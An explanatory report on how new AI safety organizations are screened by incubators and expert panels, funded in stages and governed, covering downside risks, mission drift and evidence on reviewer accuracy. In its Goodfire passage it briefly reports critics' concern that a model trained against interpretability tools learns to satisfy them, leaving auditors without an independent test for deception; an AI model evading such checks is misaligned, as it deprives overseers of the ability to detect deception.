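# How new AI safety organizations are vetted, funded in stages and overseen

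## What could go wrong when someone founds an AI safety organization?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of this work happens in small, young organizations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a tally from September 2025, lists 70 organizations that do technical research and 45 that work on policy, advocacy and related matters. Together they have the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. The number of technical organizations had been growing by roughly 24% a year, and more than half of them had five or fewer staff. These figures are rough, and several readers pointed out that the list omits groups in universities and in China.

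New organizations differ in what they do and in their legal form. Some, such as METR and Apollo Research, test AI models for dangerous abilities. Others, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, study policy. Training programs such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers. Nonprofits rely mainly on grants and often start under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes legal responsibility for them. Companies sell products or services and can raise money from investors. A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit.

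A new organization usually starts with a founding idea, which covers the problem, the approach and the plan. Many founders then join an incubator, a program that helps people find a co-founder, sharpen the idea and meet their first funders. One incubator is Catalyze Impact in London. Its 2023 plan, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, proposed three months for up to 20 people, one online and two in London, with workshops, joint assignments to test who worked well together, and pitches to donors toward the end. The pilot ran in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven organizations, some nonprofits and some companies. Next comes a seed grant, a first grant usually between $10,000 and $300,000. Of three organizations that Catalyze Impact singled out from its pilot, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 from the incubator's circle of donors, Coordinal Research $110,000 and Wiser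 Human $15,000. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* admits donors who can give at least $15,000 a year and has a separate branch for investors.

An organization that does well with its seed grant looks for a follow-on grant, a larger sum that lets it hire and grow. Catalyze hoped that at least 30% of its organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. For nonprofits, the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

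### Five kinds of harm

When an ordinary start-up fails, its investors lose their money and its staff find other jobs. An AI safety organization can do harm beyond wasting its own money, because it works on a technology that its founders believe is dangerous. Funders call this possibility "downside risk".

The most direct harm is that an organization speeds up the technology it meant to make safe. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) explain in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that this is hard to avoid because techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, often make those systems more useful too. They describe four ways that progress could then speed up: researchers can use the more useful systems to do AI research, an insight from safety work can help someone build a stronger model, people can divert money or equipment meant for safety, and impressive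 results can draw more people into building powerful AI. They also warn of a "dangerous valley", where safety work may improve a system just enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, while the risk to everyone else remains too high.

Training programs run the same risk through the people they recruit. One researcher who helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that his or her clearest effect on any participant was to send that person into capabilities work at OpenAI.

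Goodfire, a company started in 2024 to advance interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), is a disputed case. In early 2026 it announced a new line of research and a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the aim as guiding models while they learn, whereas interpretability had mostly been used to examine them after training. Critics worry that a model trained against interpretability tools will learn to satisfy them, and that auditors will lose an independent test for deception. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends the research because nobody yet knows how easily the tools break, and because the method would be too awkward for the largest training runs in the near future. Another participant in that discussion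 thought the necessary changes would take a few days of programming. People who know the subject well disagree about both whether the work is harmful and how soon it could matter, so a funder would probably find it hard to judge from a grant application.

Mission drift is an organization's gradual move away from the purpose for which it was founded and funded. The best-known example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to share its findings freely. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for developing its models, and Microsoft initially invested $1 billion. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in Claims Journal (2026), pointed out that OpenAI had later removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, a change that had gone largely unreported. When OpenAI restructured again, as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of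 California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, believes the most important is a requirement that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. State officials had to obtain this requirement because none of the early donors was in a position to do so.

The example people in the field argue about most is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 saying they wanted to put safety first. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical history, describes a shift from internal research and cautious demonstrations toward commercial models for Amazon and the military. In *AI safety needs startups*, Landes and Mawby (2026), who want more safety companies, concede that Anthropic now pushes the AI frontier forward. They also credit it with using its position to argue for limits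 on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and they do not think there are enough examples of safety companies drifting from their mission to call it a pattern.

Commercial pressure can begin very early. Luthien, a graduate of the Catalyze pilot, decided to turn from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation partly because its next accelerator required a for-profit structure. It also said grant cycles moved too slowly. The change gives a one-year-old organization new incentives, though it is not evidence that Luthien has drifted from its mission. Apollo Research (2026) made the same change in January 2026 and tried to guard against the consequences by reserving one of its three board seats for an independent director with a mandate to put the mission first. It will reserve another if the board grows to six.

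Third, a new organization can harm other people in the field. Any group that calls itself a safety organization gets some of its credibility from the others, and can damage theirs. One reader told Landes and Mawby that safety companies have "a very bad track record of sticking to their guns", and that any new one should therefore have to meet a very high standard. Founders with good intentions face distrust because of what earlier founders did. Jacques Thibodeau, a founder of Coordinal Research, asked in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* (2025) how founders could demonstrate goodwill after alumni of the research group Epoch AI had started Mechanize, a company that sells training material to AI developers.

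A new safety organization can also take up the time of talented people who would have done more good elsewhere. People able to found one can usually do other valuable work, such as joining an existing safety organization. Catalyze Impact listed this among the risks of its own program in 2023 and rated it medium likelihood. Coordinal, which set out to automate safety research, is a fair example. Its remaining founder wound it down in 2026 after two splits between co-founders, by which time the large AI companies had built much of the same tooling into their own products. However, Catalyze argued that existing organizations were growing too slowly to hire the researchers who wanted to work on safety, many of whom ended up in unrelated jobs. If that is right, some of the people a new organization takes on would not otherwise have worked on safety, so it draws less talent away from other safety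 work.

The last and least visible harm is that an organization can survive for years while achieving little. Landes and Mawby argue that grants make this easy, because a nonprofit can keep going by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its thesis is sound, without proving its worth to anyone who would use the results. A company without customers, by contrast, visibly goes bankrupt. Both have an interest in this comparison, since Landes works for BlueDot, a training organization that runs an incubator week for founders, and Mawby is building a company. Their explanation is still plausible. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a closing year for only three of the 70 technical organizations it lists, and one of those three, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reappears in the non-technical list as an advocacy group. This suggests that closure is uncommon, but it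 is weak evidence that organizations survive while achieving little, because a search for organizations mostly finds those still operating, and a young organization may deserve more time.

### What the five safeguards are

Incubators and funders use or propose five safeguards against these harms. In expert review, people who know the field judge the founding idea before anyone builds on it. A small first grant lets a funder test an idea or a team before committing a large sum. An advisory board counsels the founders but has no legal power over them, unlike a governing board, whose members are legally responsible for the organization and can replace its head. Publication conditions are grant terms that restrict or delay the release of capabilities-relevant work, meaning research or tools that make AI systems more powerful, even if their authors did not intend it. A shutdown criterion is a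 condition, stated in advance, under which a project will close.

Catalyze's 2023 plan already included two of these: a panel of experts with diverse opinions to judge research directions, and an advisory board for the incubator itself. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, sat on that board and also funded Catalyze as a regrantor, someone who gives away a donor's money at their own discretion. The main reservations he published with the grant included the possibility that the incubator would help projects that mostly advance capabilities. He recommended that Catalyze consider this when choosing projects and find an adviser who could evaluate dual-use research, which is useful for safety but also for causing harm or speeding up capabilities.

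| Safeguard | Harms it can reduce | Harms it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Plans likely to advance capabilities; talent spent on weak or duplicate ideas | Drift that starts after the review |
| Small first grant | Money and working years lost on an idea that fails | A harmful publication or a scandal, which can cost very little to produce |
| Advisory board | Blunders that would hurt others' reputation; dual-use results that founders overlook | Anything founders do against advice |
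| Publication conditions | Release of capabilities-relevant work | Know-how that staff take to another employer; conduct after the grant ends |
| Shutdown criterion | Survival without results; talent tied up in a failing project | Harm already done; organizations with other income |

These five safeguards protect least against mission drift. Four of them depend on a founder who still needs the donor's money or still listens to advice, and commercial success makes both less likely. The fifth, expert review, happens too early to catch drift. Catalyze saw this gap and planned to help founders write a charter that would make drift legally harder, and to help them vet investors and board members. Like these measures, Apollo's reserved board seats work through legal control of the organization.

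### How large is the downside?

How much effort these safeguards are worth depends on how often founders do serious harm and how severe the harm is. The fullest public debate on this followed Ryan Kidd's (2025) essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, which urged the field to give founders more status and money. Kidd warned readers that he was a founder himself and had less evidence for his views than he would like.

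Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. He too wanted more organizations, provided that their founders had a strategic understanding of the problem and had shown it, preferably in public writing. He expected that simply encouraging young people to start something would typically produce a company selling the big laboratories "vaguely safety-adjacent" reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which an AI model practices and is rewarded for success. He guessed that such companies make things worse, but said he was not confident. He also feared that a growing field would attract applicants who learn to game its selection process.

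Kidd answered that he knew of two start-ups of this kind that had come out of the AI safety field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. His own main examples of safety founders were the people behind groups such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only just become very profitable, so a low count was to be expected. He offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within one to two years, a period that ends in late 2027.

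Kidd and Habryka are measuring different things. Kidd uses his count to answer the narrow prediction about training environments, and it excludes by design OpenAI and Anthropic, the cases on which Habryka's view mainly rests. It also gives every organization the same weight. If each of the 150 did one unit of good, the two start-ups would each have to do 75 units of harm to cancel it, which seems a lot for a small supplier in a crowded market but is easy to imagine for a company that leads the whole industry. So the count is decent evidence that a typical new organization is not harmful, but very little evidence about the rare large one. Anthropic's overall effect would change the total more than all the small organizations together, and people in the field have not agreed on whether that effect has been good or bad.

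Another commenter on Kidd's essay went further and argued that safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors in ordinary start-ups like founders who take wild chances, because an investor can lose only the money put in but can gain without limit. Suppose a project costs one unit and has even odds of producing 100 units of benefit or 100 units of harm. If the investor collects the benefit and can lose only the stake, the investor's expected gain is 49.5 units. The world also bears the harm, so its expected gain is zero. Backing many such projects makes the investor's return more dependable but leaves the world's expected gain at zero. In AI safety, the commenter argued, the possible harm is unlimited. The commenter also cited the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each act alone, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the idea.

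Kidd thought the harm would be smaller, because so much money and effort already goes into making AI more capable that a small organization can hardly add to it. Landes and Mawby make a similar argument. They start from an estimate that spending on capabilities is about 250 times spending on safety, and conclude that finding strongly positive projects matters more than excluding every doubtful one. Kidd's exceptions were a new developer of frontier models on the scale of the French company Mistral, an advocacy group that poisons the debate, and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras.

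His reply is convincing for most of what small safety organizations do. A monitoring tool or a policy paper will not noticeably speed up an industry this large. The exceptions are harder to handle because a reviewer has to recognize them in advance. In 2015 OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory that promised to share its findings freely, and neither its legal form nor its stated purpose would have identified it as an exception.

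## Can expert reviewers tell good founding ideas from bad ones?

Expert review is the only one of the five safeguards that can stop a bad organization before it exists. But reviewers have little to go on except a written plan, and OpenAI's early years suggest that a plan may contain no sign of what the organization will become. Studies of ordinary start-ups suggest that experts can pick out promising ideas slightly better than chance in some industries but not in others. Funders of AI safety most need to know whether experts can recognize an idea that would do harm, and those studies did not test this.

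### Two ways to choose an idea

In some incubators, a panel picks among the ideas that applicants bring. In others, the incubator's own researchers pick the ideas and then look for people to carry them out.

Catalyze Impact's 2023 plan expected technical applicants to bring a proposal for a research organization. Staff would make a first selection and show it to a panel of outside experts, who were meant to hold diverse opinions. The panel would judge whether each proposal had a clear path to impact, whether the organization could grow, and how promising the proposal was. The last criterion lets the experts decide what "promising" means. They can respond to a strength or flaw that a standard form would not cover, but two of them may also like the same proposal for incompatible reasons.

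None of these criteria covers whether a proposal could do harm. Catalyze worried that it might incubate organizations that speed up capabilities research, but it thought this unlikely and planned to prevent it by choosing founders who cared about safety and helping them write protective charters. It wanted the panel to find the best proposals, but it also rated as medium to high the risk that many of its organizations would achieve little, partly because their research plans might prove less useful than expected.

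A question about harm would have been relevant in the pilot. One for-profit in that cohort was building tools to automate evaluations and interpretability research. It said in Catalyze's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* that it would keep some of its infrastructure private, partly because of dual-use risks. It also expected to speed up entire research agendas. A reviewer would have to guess whether such tools will mainly help safety researchers or anyone who trains models.

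Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, started from the ideas. In 2023 its Existential Security Team set out to launch projects against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, the team judged ideas on potential impact, cost, downside risk, how easily someone could pilot them, and neglectedness, meaning how little others were already doing. The steps appear in Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*:

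1. The team collected about 300 ideas, roughly 80% of them from outsiders.
2. Three researchers scored the ideas in a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each. In such a model, a reviewer scores an idea on preset criteria and gives some criteria more weight than others in the total.
3. One or two trusted people from each relevant field looked at the top ideas and marked any that seemed especially good or bad.
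4. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the best 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. For some ideas the team went back to the experts.
5. The team published 20 ideas and held back others that it considered confidential, sensitive or particularly risky.

All this took about 100 hours. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that this work was shallow and estimated that if it spent another five to ten hours on any listed idea, it would drop that idea about 40% of the time.

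The team mostly used downside risk to decide who should attempt a project, and seldom to rule the project out. It warned that anyone helping capabilities researchers move into safety would need a deep understanding of the blurry line between capabilities and safety work. A badly run large prize for alignment research could damage the field's reputation and spoil later attempts. The team would encourage only a few well-placed people to take on the most delicate projects, such as getting AI companies to coordinate. A panel that reviews applicants' own ideas has less control, because rejected applicants can still go ahead with money from elsewhere.

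Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that works mostly on global health and animal welfare, uses a longer version of the same method. The process described in *Our Research Process 2021-2022* starts with 200 to 350 ideas. Two researchers independently rate each one for 2 to 12 minutes, which cuts the list to about 60. They then spend half an hour per idea on each of three steps, which are assessing the strength of the evidence, judging how hard the idea would be to carry out, and modeling its costs and benefits. About 15 ideas remain, and each gets a report that takes five to ten hours and includes a search for evidence against it. The last 5 to 10 get 700 to 900 hours of research in total, followed by expert review and a final meeting to choose two to four to recommend. Drawing up the long list and cutting it to about 15 ideas takes roughly 370 hours, compared with the 100 that Rethink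 Priorities spent to reach 20.

Charity Entrepreneurship values experts largely as critics, since they often know what tends to go wrong in their field and can quickly find the weak point in a plan. Its parent organization, Ambitious Impact (AIM), now also considers ideas from trusted collaborators and applicants, and aims to hold them to the same criteria. For its September 2026 cohort, however, AIM accepted only applicants who did not already have their own idea for a global health organization.

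Newer AI safety programs often choose the person before the idea. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), an advertisement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offers a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partners to someone who will work out what to build during that year. GovAI can then watch an idea develop for months, though by then it is also the founder's employer and supporter. Other programs move much faster. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, December 2026) describes taking five days to recruit and vet 30 participants for a two-week co-founding sprint, which leaves little time to examine what each of them might build.

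### What became of the Rethink Priorities program

Rethink Priorities' team for this work planned to finish a first ranking by the end of April 2023 and five detailed memos by the end of June, in time for a possible meeting of entrepreneurs that summer. It hoped to launch one new project by the end of October.

Ben Snodin, who led the team, published his reflections that December. The team had put about two and a half person-years into the work between April and December. It seriously considered 19 of the roughly 300 ideas and looked for founders for 4. One founding team, with about $65,000, was due to start work in January 2024 on a program to prepare university students for careers in US policy. Rethink Priorities had also begun running an AI advocacy project itself. Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year.

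Rethink Priorities then stopped incubating by default and looked at other ways to support good projects, such as running them in-house. Funding was scarcer than the team expected, and funders doubted the whole approach. Some questioned whether it works to give founders an idea they did not come up with. AI projects also needed founders who already knew the field, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs, and several of the ideas were better suited to an existing organization than to a new one.

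These are mostly problems of money and people, but Snodin also came to doubt how his team had chosen ideas. He recalled that the weighted factor model's results were not very different from the team's first intuitions. That is unsurprising if, as he also said, the team knew little about each project when scoring it. At least once, an area turned out to be far more crowded than a fairly thorough check had suggested. He thought the team would have done better to find out what the people most central to the field believed, because their knowledge matters more than the risk that they share a bias. He held all these views with low confidence.

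One founding team is far too few to show whether Rethink Priorities chose well. The program does show that careful research on ideas is slow in AI safety and can end with no one to act on it. However, the team ran a full founder search for only one project and could not offer founders much financial security. When Rethink Priorities later formed another AI team, Marcus Davis, one of its founders, still named incubating new groups as something the organization might be unusually good at.

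### What studies of start-ups found

To test reviewers properly, a researcher needs their opinions from before the ventures started, a record of how the ventures turned out, and some assurance that the opinions did not cause the outcomes. The last condition is hard to meet because investors fund the ventures they like.

When someone from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brings a business idea to the university's mentoring service, a staff member writes a short standard summary with little about the founders. Volunteer mentors, most of them experienced entrepreneurs and executives, read the summary and say whether they would like to help. The founders never learn how many volunteered, and the service assigns two to four mentors regardless of that number. In *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) counted the volunteers for 652 ventures that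 joined between 2005 and 2012 and checked which ones later reached regular sales.

Overall, 22.4% of the ventures reached regular sales. When the mentors' interest was one standard deviation above average (about as far above average as a typical strong idea), the chance rose by 3.8 percentage points. A funder who backed 100 such ventures would see about 26 reach regular sales, compared with 22 of 100 average ones, which is a real but small improvement.

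Whether experts can tell good ideas from bad ones also depends on the industry. The final version of *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020), which covers 537 ventures and 251 experts, found that experts could tell better ideas from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or business software. A plausible reason is that a plan for a medical device contains technical claims that an experienced reader can assess, while an app's success depends on customers' tastes and how well the team executes the idea.

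Knowing the industry did not seem essential. In the earlier version, Scott and colleagues traced much of the predictive power to mentors with little or no experience in the venture's field. Only a small minority of the mentors were specialists, so this does not show that expertise hurts. The researchers tentatively suggest that the predictive power came mostly from combining many different opinions. Each summary went to an average of 144 mentors, of whom about six volunteered.

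*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, reports a less encouraging result from Nigeria. The government's YouWiN! competition drew 23,844 applicants in 2011, its first year. After a basic screening and a short training course, 4,517 submitted full business plans, which averaged 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges with local business knowledge marked the anonymized plans on ten criteria, usually spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and averaging at least 225 plans per judge. About 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost $50,000.

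Three years later, McKenzie and Sansone had data on 2,128 firms. They analyzed winners and losers separately because the grants helped firms grow. Among the losers, the judges' scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative. Among the winners, firms with higher scores had somewhat more employees, but the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for grant size.

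The winners' scores varied widely, from 30 to 91 out of 100. The judges were also careful, as an independent team re-marked 204 plans and came within 0.4 points of the original average. Two sets of markers can therefore agree closely on average and still fail to predict outcomes. However, the mark for the owner's ability to manage did predict all four outcomes among the losers. The judges' overall assessment of a plan's promise, which is close to what Catalyze wanted from its panel, did not predict success among winners or losers.

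Computer models also predicted the firms' results poorly. Simple models using facts such as age, gender and score on a reasoning test did better than the judges for firms that had not won, but still explained less than 15% of the differences between those firms. Machine learning methods with 566 possible predictors were no better on average. Even the best models identified only about a fifth of the firms that finished in the top tenth.

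Differences in screening could explain why the two studies seem to conflict. MIT's service turned away almost nobody, so its mentors saw weak ideas as well as strong ones, whereas the Nigerian judges saw only plans that had passed a first screening. The differences between those plans may have been too subtle to matter much. A panel that sees only what an incubator's staff have selected is in the same position as the Nigerian judges.

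### How much carries over to AI safety

Technical safety research probably resembles the sectors where MIT's mentors did well, because a knowledgeable reader can check the claims in, for example, a proposal for a new way to monitor AI models. Advocacy groups and training programs depend more on timing and execution, so reviewers will probably judge them less accurately. This is a guess from the pattern in the MIT data, and no one has tested it on AI safety organizations. The effect may also be weaker with fewer reviewers, since an AI safety panel has a handful of members and MIT asked well over a hundred people.

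The bigger difference is that outsiders can observe whether a start-up reaches regular sales, whereas a safety organization may publish well-regarded papers for years without anyone knowing whether it lowered the risk from AI. Its reviewers therefore rarely find out whether they were right and have little chance to improve. A company can also succeed commercially while increasing that risk. A mentor who predicted in 2015 that OpenAI would sell a popular product would have been counted as correct in the MIT study, whatever the company's effect on safety.

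McKenzie and Sansone considered whether their judges were better at identifying the worst ideas than at ranking the good ones, and concluded that this did not explain the poor results. However, the worst outcome in their study was a business closing. Neither study tracked harm to other people, which a plan can cause by succeeding.

Charity Entrepreneurship has come closest to choosing ideas under similar conditions. In 2022 it researched health security, which includes the prevention of engineered pandemics, and found the data poor. It responded by asking more experts at more stages, doing more theoretical work, and looking for ideas that several kinds of evidence supported. The researcher who described the process felt that it had gone fairly well, but said this feeling was not strong evidence. The incubator's longer record is also inconclusive. It had helped launch more than 50 charities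 by 2025, but Giving What We Can wrote in *AIM*, a guide for donors, that it knew of no impact-focused evaluator that had assessed the program directly.

### What a panel would catch, and what it would miss

A good panel can catch most harmful proposals and still be wrong about most of the proposals it flags. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5 of 100 proposals would lead to harmful organizations, and that a panel flags 80% of the harmful ones and 15% of the harmless ones. It flags 4 harmful proposals and about 14 harmless ones, so nearly four out of five flags are false alarms. Only one of the 82 proposals that pass is harmful, which lowers the share of harmful proposals from 5% to 1.2%.

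Rejecting everything the panel flags would block 4 harmful organizations and 14 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful organization does at least three and a half times as much damage as a harmless one does good. This assumes that all harmless ideas are equally valuable and that rejected ideas are never pursued. A funder who thinks the damage is smaller could instead ask flagged organizations more questions.

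The example so far assumes that the panel spots every kind of harm equally well. Now suppose that two of the five harmful proposals are of a kind that no reviewer considers dangerous. The panel still flags 80% of the other three but always misses these two. The table shows averages over many batches of 100 proposals and adds a second panel that can also flag a proposal.

| Review | Harmful ideas flagged | Harmless ideas flagged | Harmful ideas let through |
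|---|---|---|---|
| One panel, no blind spot | 4.0 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| One panel, blind to two harmful ideas | 2.4 | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| Two panels with independent errors | 4.8 | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Two panels with the same blind spot | 2.9 | 26.4 | 2.1 |

If the reviewers share a blind spot, the number of harmful proposals that get through rises from 1 to 2.6. A second panel helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first panel's. If it has the same blind spot, it flags another 12 harmless ideas and catches, on average, only half of one more harmful proposal. The reviewers would have no warning, since they would all agree that the two dangerous proposals in their blind spot were fine.

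Blind spots of this sort are easy to find. One idea that Charity Entrepreneurship recommended in its health security research was to promote academic guidelines against dangerous dual-use biology. A reader asked whether its estimate of the deaths at stake included deliberate misuse of such research, which the reader thought was a large part of the danger. The researchers replied by explaining other parts of the model, but did not say that they had included it. The reader pointed out that if they had not, the same gap might have affected how they ranked the ideas they rejected.

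In AI safety, experts also disagree about which ideas belong among the harmful five. In its 2026 advertisement, GovAI gives Trajectory Labs as an example of what alumni of its programs have launched. The company builds safety evaluations and reinforcement learning environments for the leading AI laboratories. Habryka suspects that companies selling such environments make things worse. Whether a panel quickly approves or rejects the next such company might depend on which camp its members come from. Nobody can measure what percentage of harmful ideas a panel catches until people agree on which ideas are harmful.

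This supports Catalyze's request for diverse opinions and counts against Snodin's preference for the people most central to the field. Those people know the most about a proposal, but they have read and discussed the same things for years. The MIT results suggest that thoughtful outsiders can add something, at least if there are enough of them. A sensible panel would probably include both groups and collect each member's written opinion before any discussion, as MIT in effect did with its mentors.

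### Can applicants learn to fool the reviewers?

Reviews may also become less accurate as applicants learn what reviewers like. Habryka and Ryan Kidd argued about this in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd did not see why rapid growth should lower the field's quality, since grantmakers and training programs could keep their standards high.

Habryka replied that standards change under pressure. People the field rejects may feel they deserve its money and status, and some will try to get in by other means. They learn which phrases and credentials impress reviewers, or try to weaken the judgment of the people who decide. Each signal then becomes a less reliable guide to the person or plan behind it. He compared this to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, and to elite universities under pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

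Kidd answered with figures from his own program, MATS. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among those who finished every stage of the application. The share of would-be mentors it accepted fell from 100% to 27% for the winter 2026 program. He said that mentors' ratings of participants, coding test scores and job placements had all improved, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower the program's standards.

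Habryka pointed out that the acceptance rates do not answer his concern, because he expects growing competition for places to cause the problem. Suppose the people behind harmful proposals to the made-up panel learn to describe them better, so that it catches 40% of them instead of 80%. The panel now flags 2 harmful proposals and still flags 14 harmless ones. Three harmful proposals get through instead of one, but the panel looks almost as strict from the outside because the total it flags has only fallen from 18 to 16.

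Mentor ratings are better evidence, because mentors see months of work, which is much harder to fake than an application. Habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because MATS now has more mentors who mainly want skill in machine learning. Kidd himself described a shift from theoretical to experimental research, and welcomed participants spending more time on experiments than on strategy papers. So the ratings may well show that MATS has become better at finding what its current mentors want, but they cannot show that it is equally good at finding what Habryka wants.

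Habryka's evidence is weaker. He said that half the participants at the end of a recent program could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival, but Kidd, who knows far more of the participants, disagreed. Even if Habryka is right, the cause could be the change in what MATS looks for rather than gaming. The mechanism he describes is plausible and familiar from other fields, but he has not shown that it is already happening here.

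Better data could settle much of this. MATS could compare ratings by the same mentors across several years, as Habryka suggested. An incubator could mix old and new proposals, remove the dates, have the same reviewers score them all, and check whether high scores predict what the founders went on to do less reliably for the new proposals than for the old ones.

Panels that review founding ideas should be less reassured by MATS than Kidd is. MATS can test applicants' coding and then watch them work, while a panel reads a document that its author can polish, often knowing the panel's criteria. Choosing ideas before choosing who will carry them out removes much of the temptation to polish. Outsiders submitted most of the ideas on Rethink Priorities' long list, but they were not applying for money to carry them out.

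## Does a small first grant limit the damage and show what deserves more?

When a funder can't learn much from a written plan, it can pay for a cheap attempt and judge that instead. A small first grant limits what the funder can lose, and evidence from energy start-ups suggests that it can help a young organization a great deal. But it shows who deserves more only if the money pays for a real test and a funder with more money is ready to act on the result, and AI safety organizations cannot count on either.

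### Why funders start small

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain the logic with a project that costs $110 to bring to market. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it returns $100 on average and an investor should refuse it. If the investor can first run a test that comes out well one time in ten, and a project with a good result has a 10% chance of success, the overall chance of success is still 1%. But the investor now pays the $110 only after a good result, when the project is worth on average $890 more than it costs. With a one in ten chance of that result, the test is worth running at any price below $89.

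Economists call this freedom to continue or stop a real option. It is most valuable where forecasts are poor, as they are for start-ups. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of American companies that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. At one successful venture capital firm, the scores partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of 0.1 with the eventual returns, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Like the judges in Nigeria, the partners were comparing proposals that had already passed a screening. Venture capitalists deal with this uncertainty by starting small, stopping most projects and putting ever larger sums into the few that do well.

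Starting small helps less when early results are uninformative. Investors may have to fund a large plant before they know whether a new way of producing renewable energy is profitable, and venture capitalists have largely stopped funding start-ups of this kind. Some AI safety work probably has the same problem. An advocacy group may need years before anyone can tell whether it changed a law, whereas a team with $100,000 can build a prototype monitoring tool and see whether it catches misbehaving models.

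The funder also has to be willing to stop funding a project. Kerr and colleagues observe that large corporations often struggle with this, partly because the managers in charge worry about their careers. Venture capital firms often bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider judges the project afresh.

### An example with ten projects

Suppose ten projects need $1 million each. Two would produce $4 million of value each and the other eight would produce nothing, but nobody knows which two. A donor who funds all ten spends $10 million and gets $8 million of value, a loss of $2 million.

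The donor could instead give each project the first $100,000 and pay the remaining $900,000 only to those that pass a test. If the test is right 80% of the time, then on average 1.6 of the two good projects and 1.6 of the eight bad ones pass. The donor spends $3.9 million and gets $6.4 million of value, for a net gain of about $2.5 million.

If the seed grant is too small for anyone to learn from, the test is a coin toss. One good project and four bad ones then go on to the second stage, and the donor loses $1.5 million. A project that passes still has only a one-in-five chance of being good, so it is worth $800,000 on average but costs another $900,000. The donor would lose less by stopping all ten projects after the first stage, and would lose nothing by never starting.

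| How the donor proceeds | Projects funded in full | Total spent | Value produced | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds everything outright | 10 | $10.0M | $8.0M | −$2.0M |
| $100,000 seed, test right 80% of the time | 3.2 | $3.9M | $6.4M | +$2.5M |
| $100,000 seed, test a coin toss | 5 | $5.5M | $4.0M | −$1.5M |
| $200,000 seed, test right 80% of the time | 3.2 | $4.6M | $6.4M | +$1.8M |
| $200,000 seed, test right 90% of the time | 2.6 | $4.1M | $7.2M | +$3.1M |

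With a $100,000 seed grant, the donor breaks even when the test is right about 61% of the time. Doubling the grant pays off if it raises the test's accuracy to 90%, but wastes about $700,000 if accuracy stays at 80%. So the right size for a first grant is whatever the most informative early test costs, which differs from project to project. Even when staging works well, it stops some good projects, one in five if the test is right 80% of the time.

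### What AI safety funders offer now

EA Funds, which pools donations and has specialists give them away, launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. The new fund's grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, and it does not expect to make any above about $1 million. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000.

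EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and that many large funders do not handle grants of that size. It also thinks more people would try to found organizations if early money were reliable, since they now have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. It accepts applications from anyone at any time, partly to find projects it would not have thought to ask for.

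Like a venture capitalist, EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few large successes to justify the rest. This approach works only with many grants. The fund started with about $1 million, which would pay for fewer than seven grants at the top of its usual range. If each grant had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a large success, there would be about a 70% chance that none of seven grants did. EA Funds hopes to raise several times more. It has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026.

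Catalyze Impact expects its donor circle to give a new nonprofit around $50,000 to $300,000. Members see three to six proposals each round, mostly from Catalyze's own incubator. They can choose among them or leave the decision to independent regrantors, and no round has a minimum donation.

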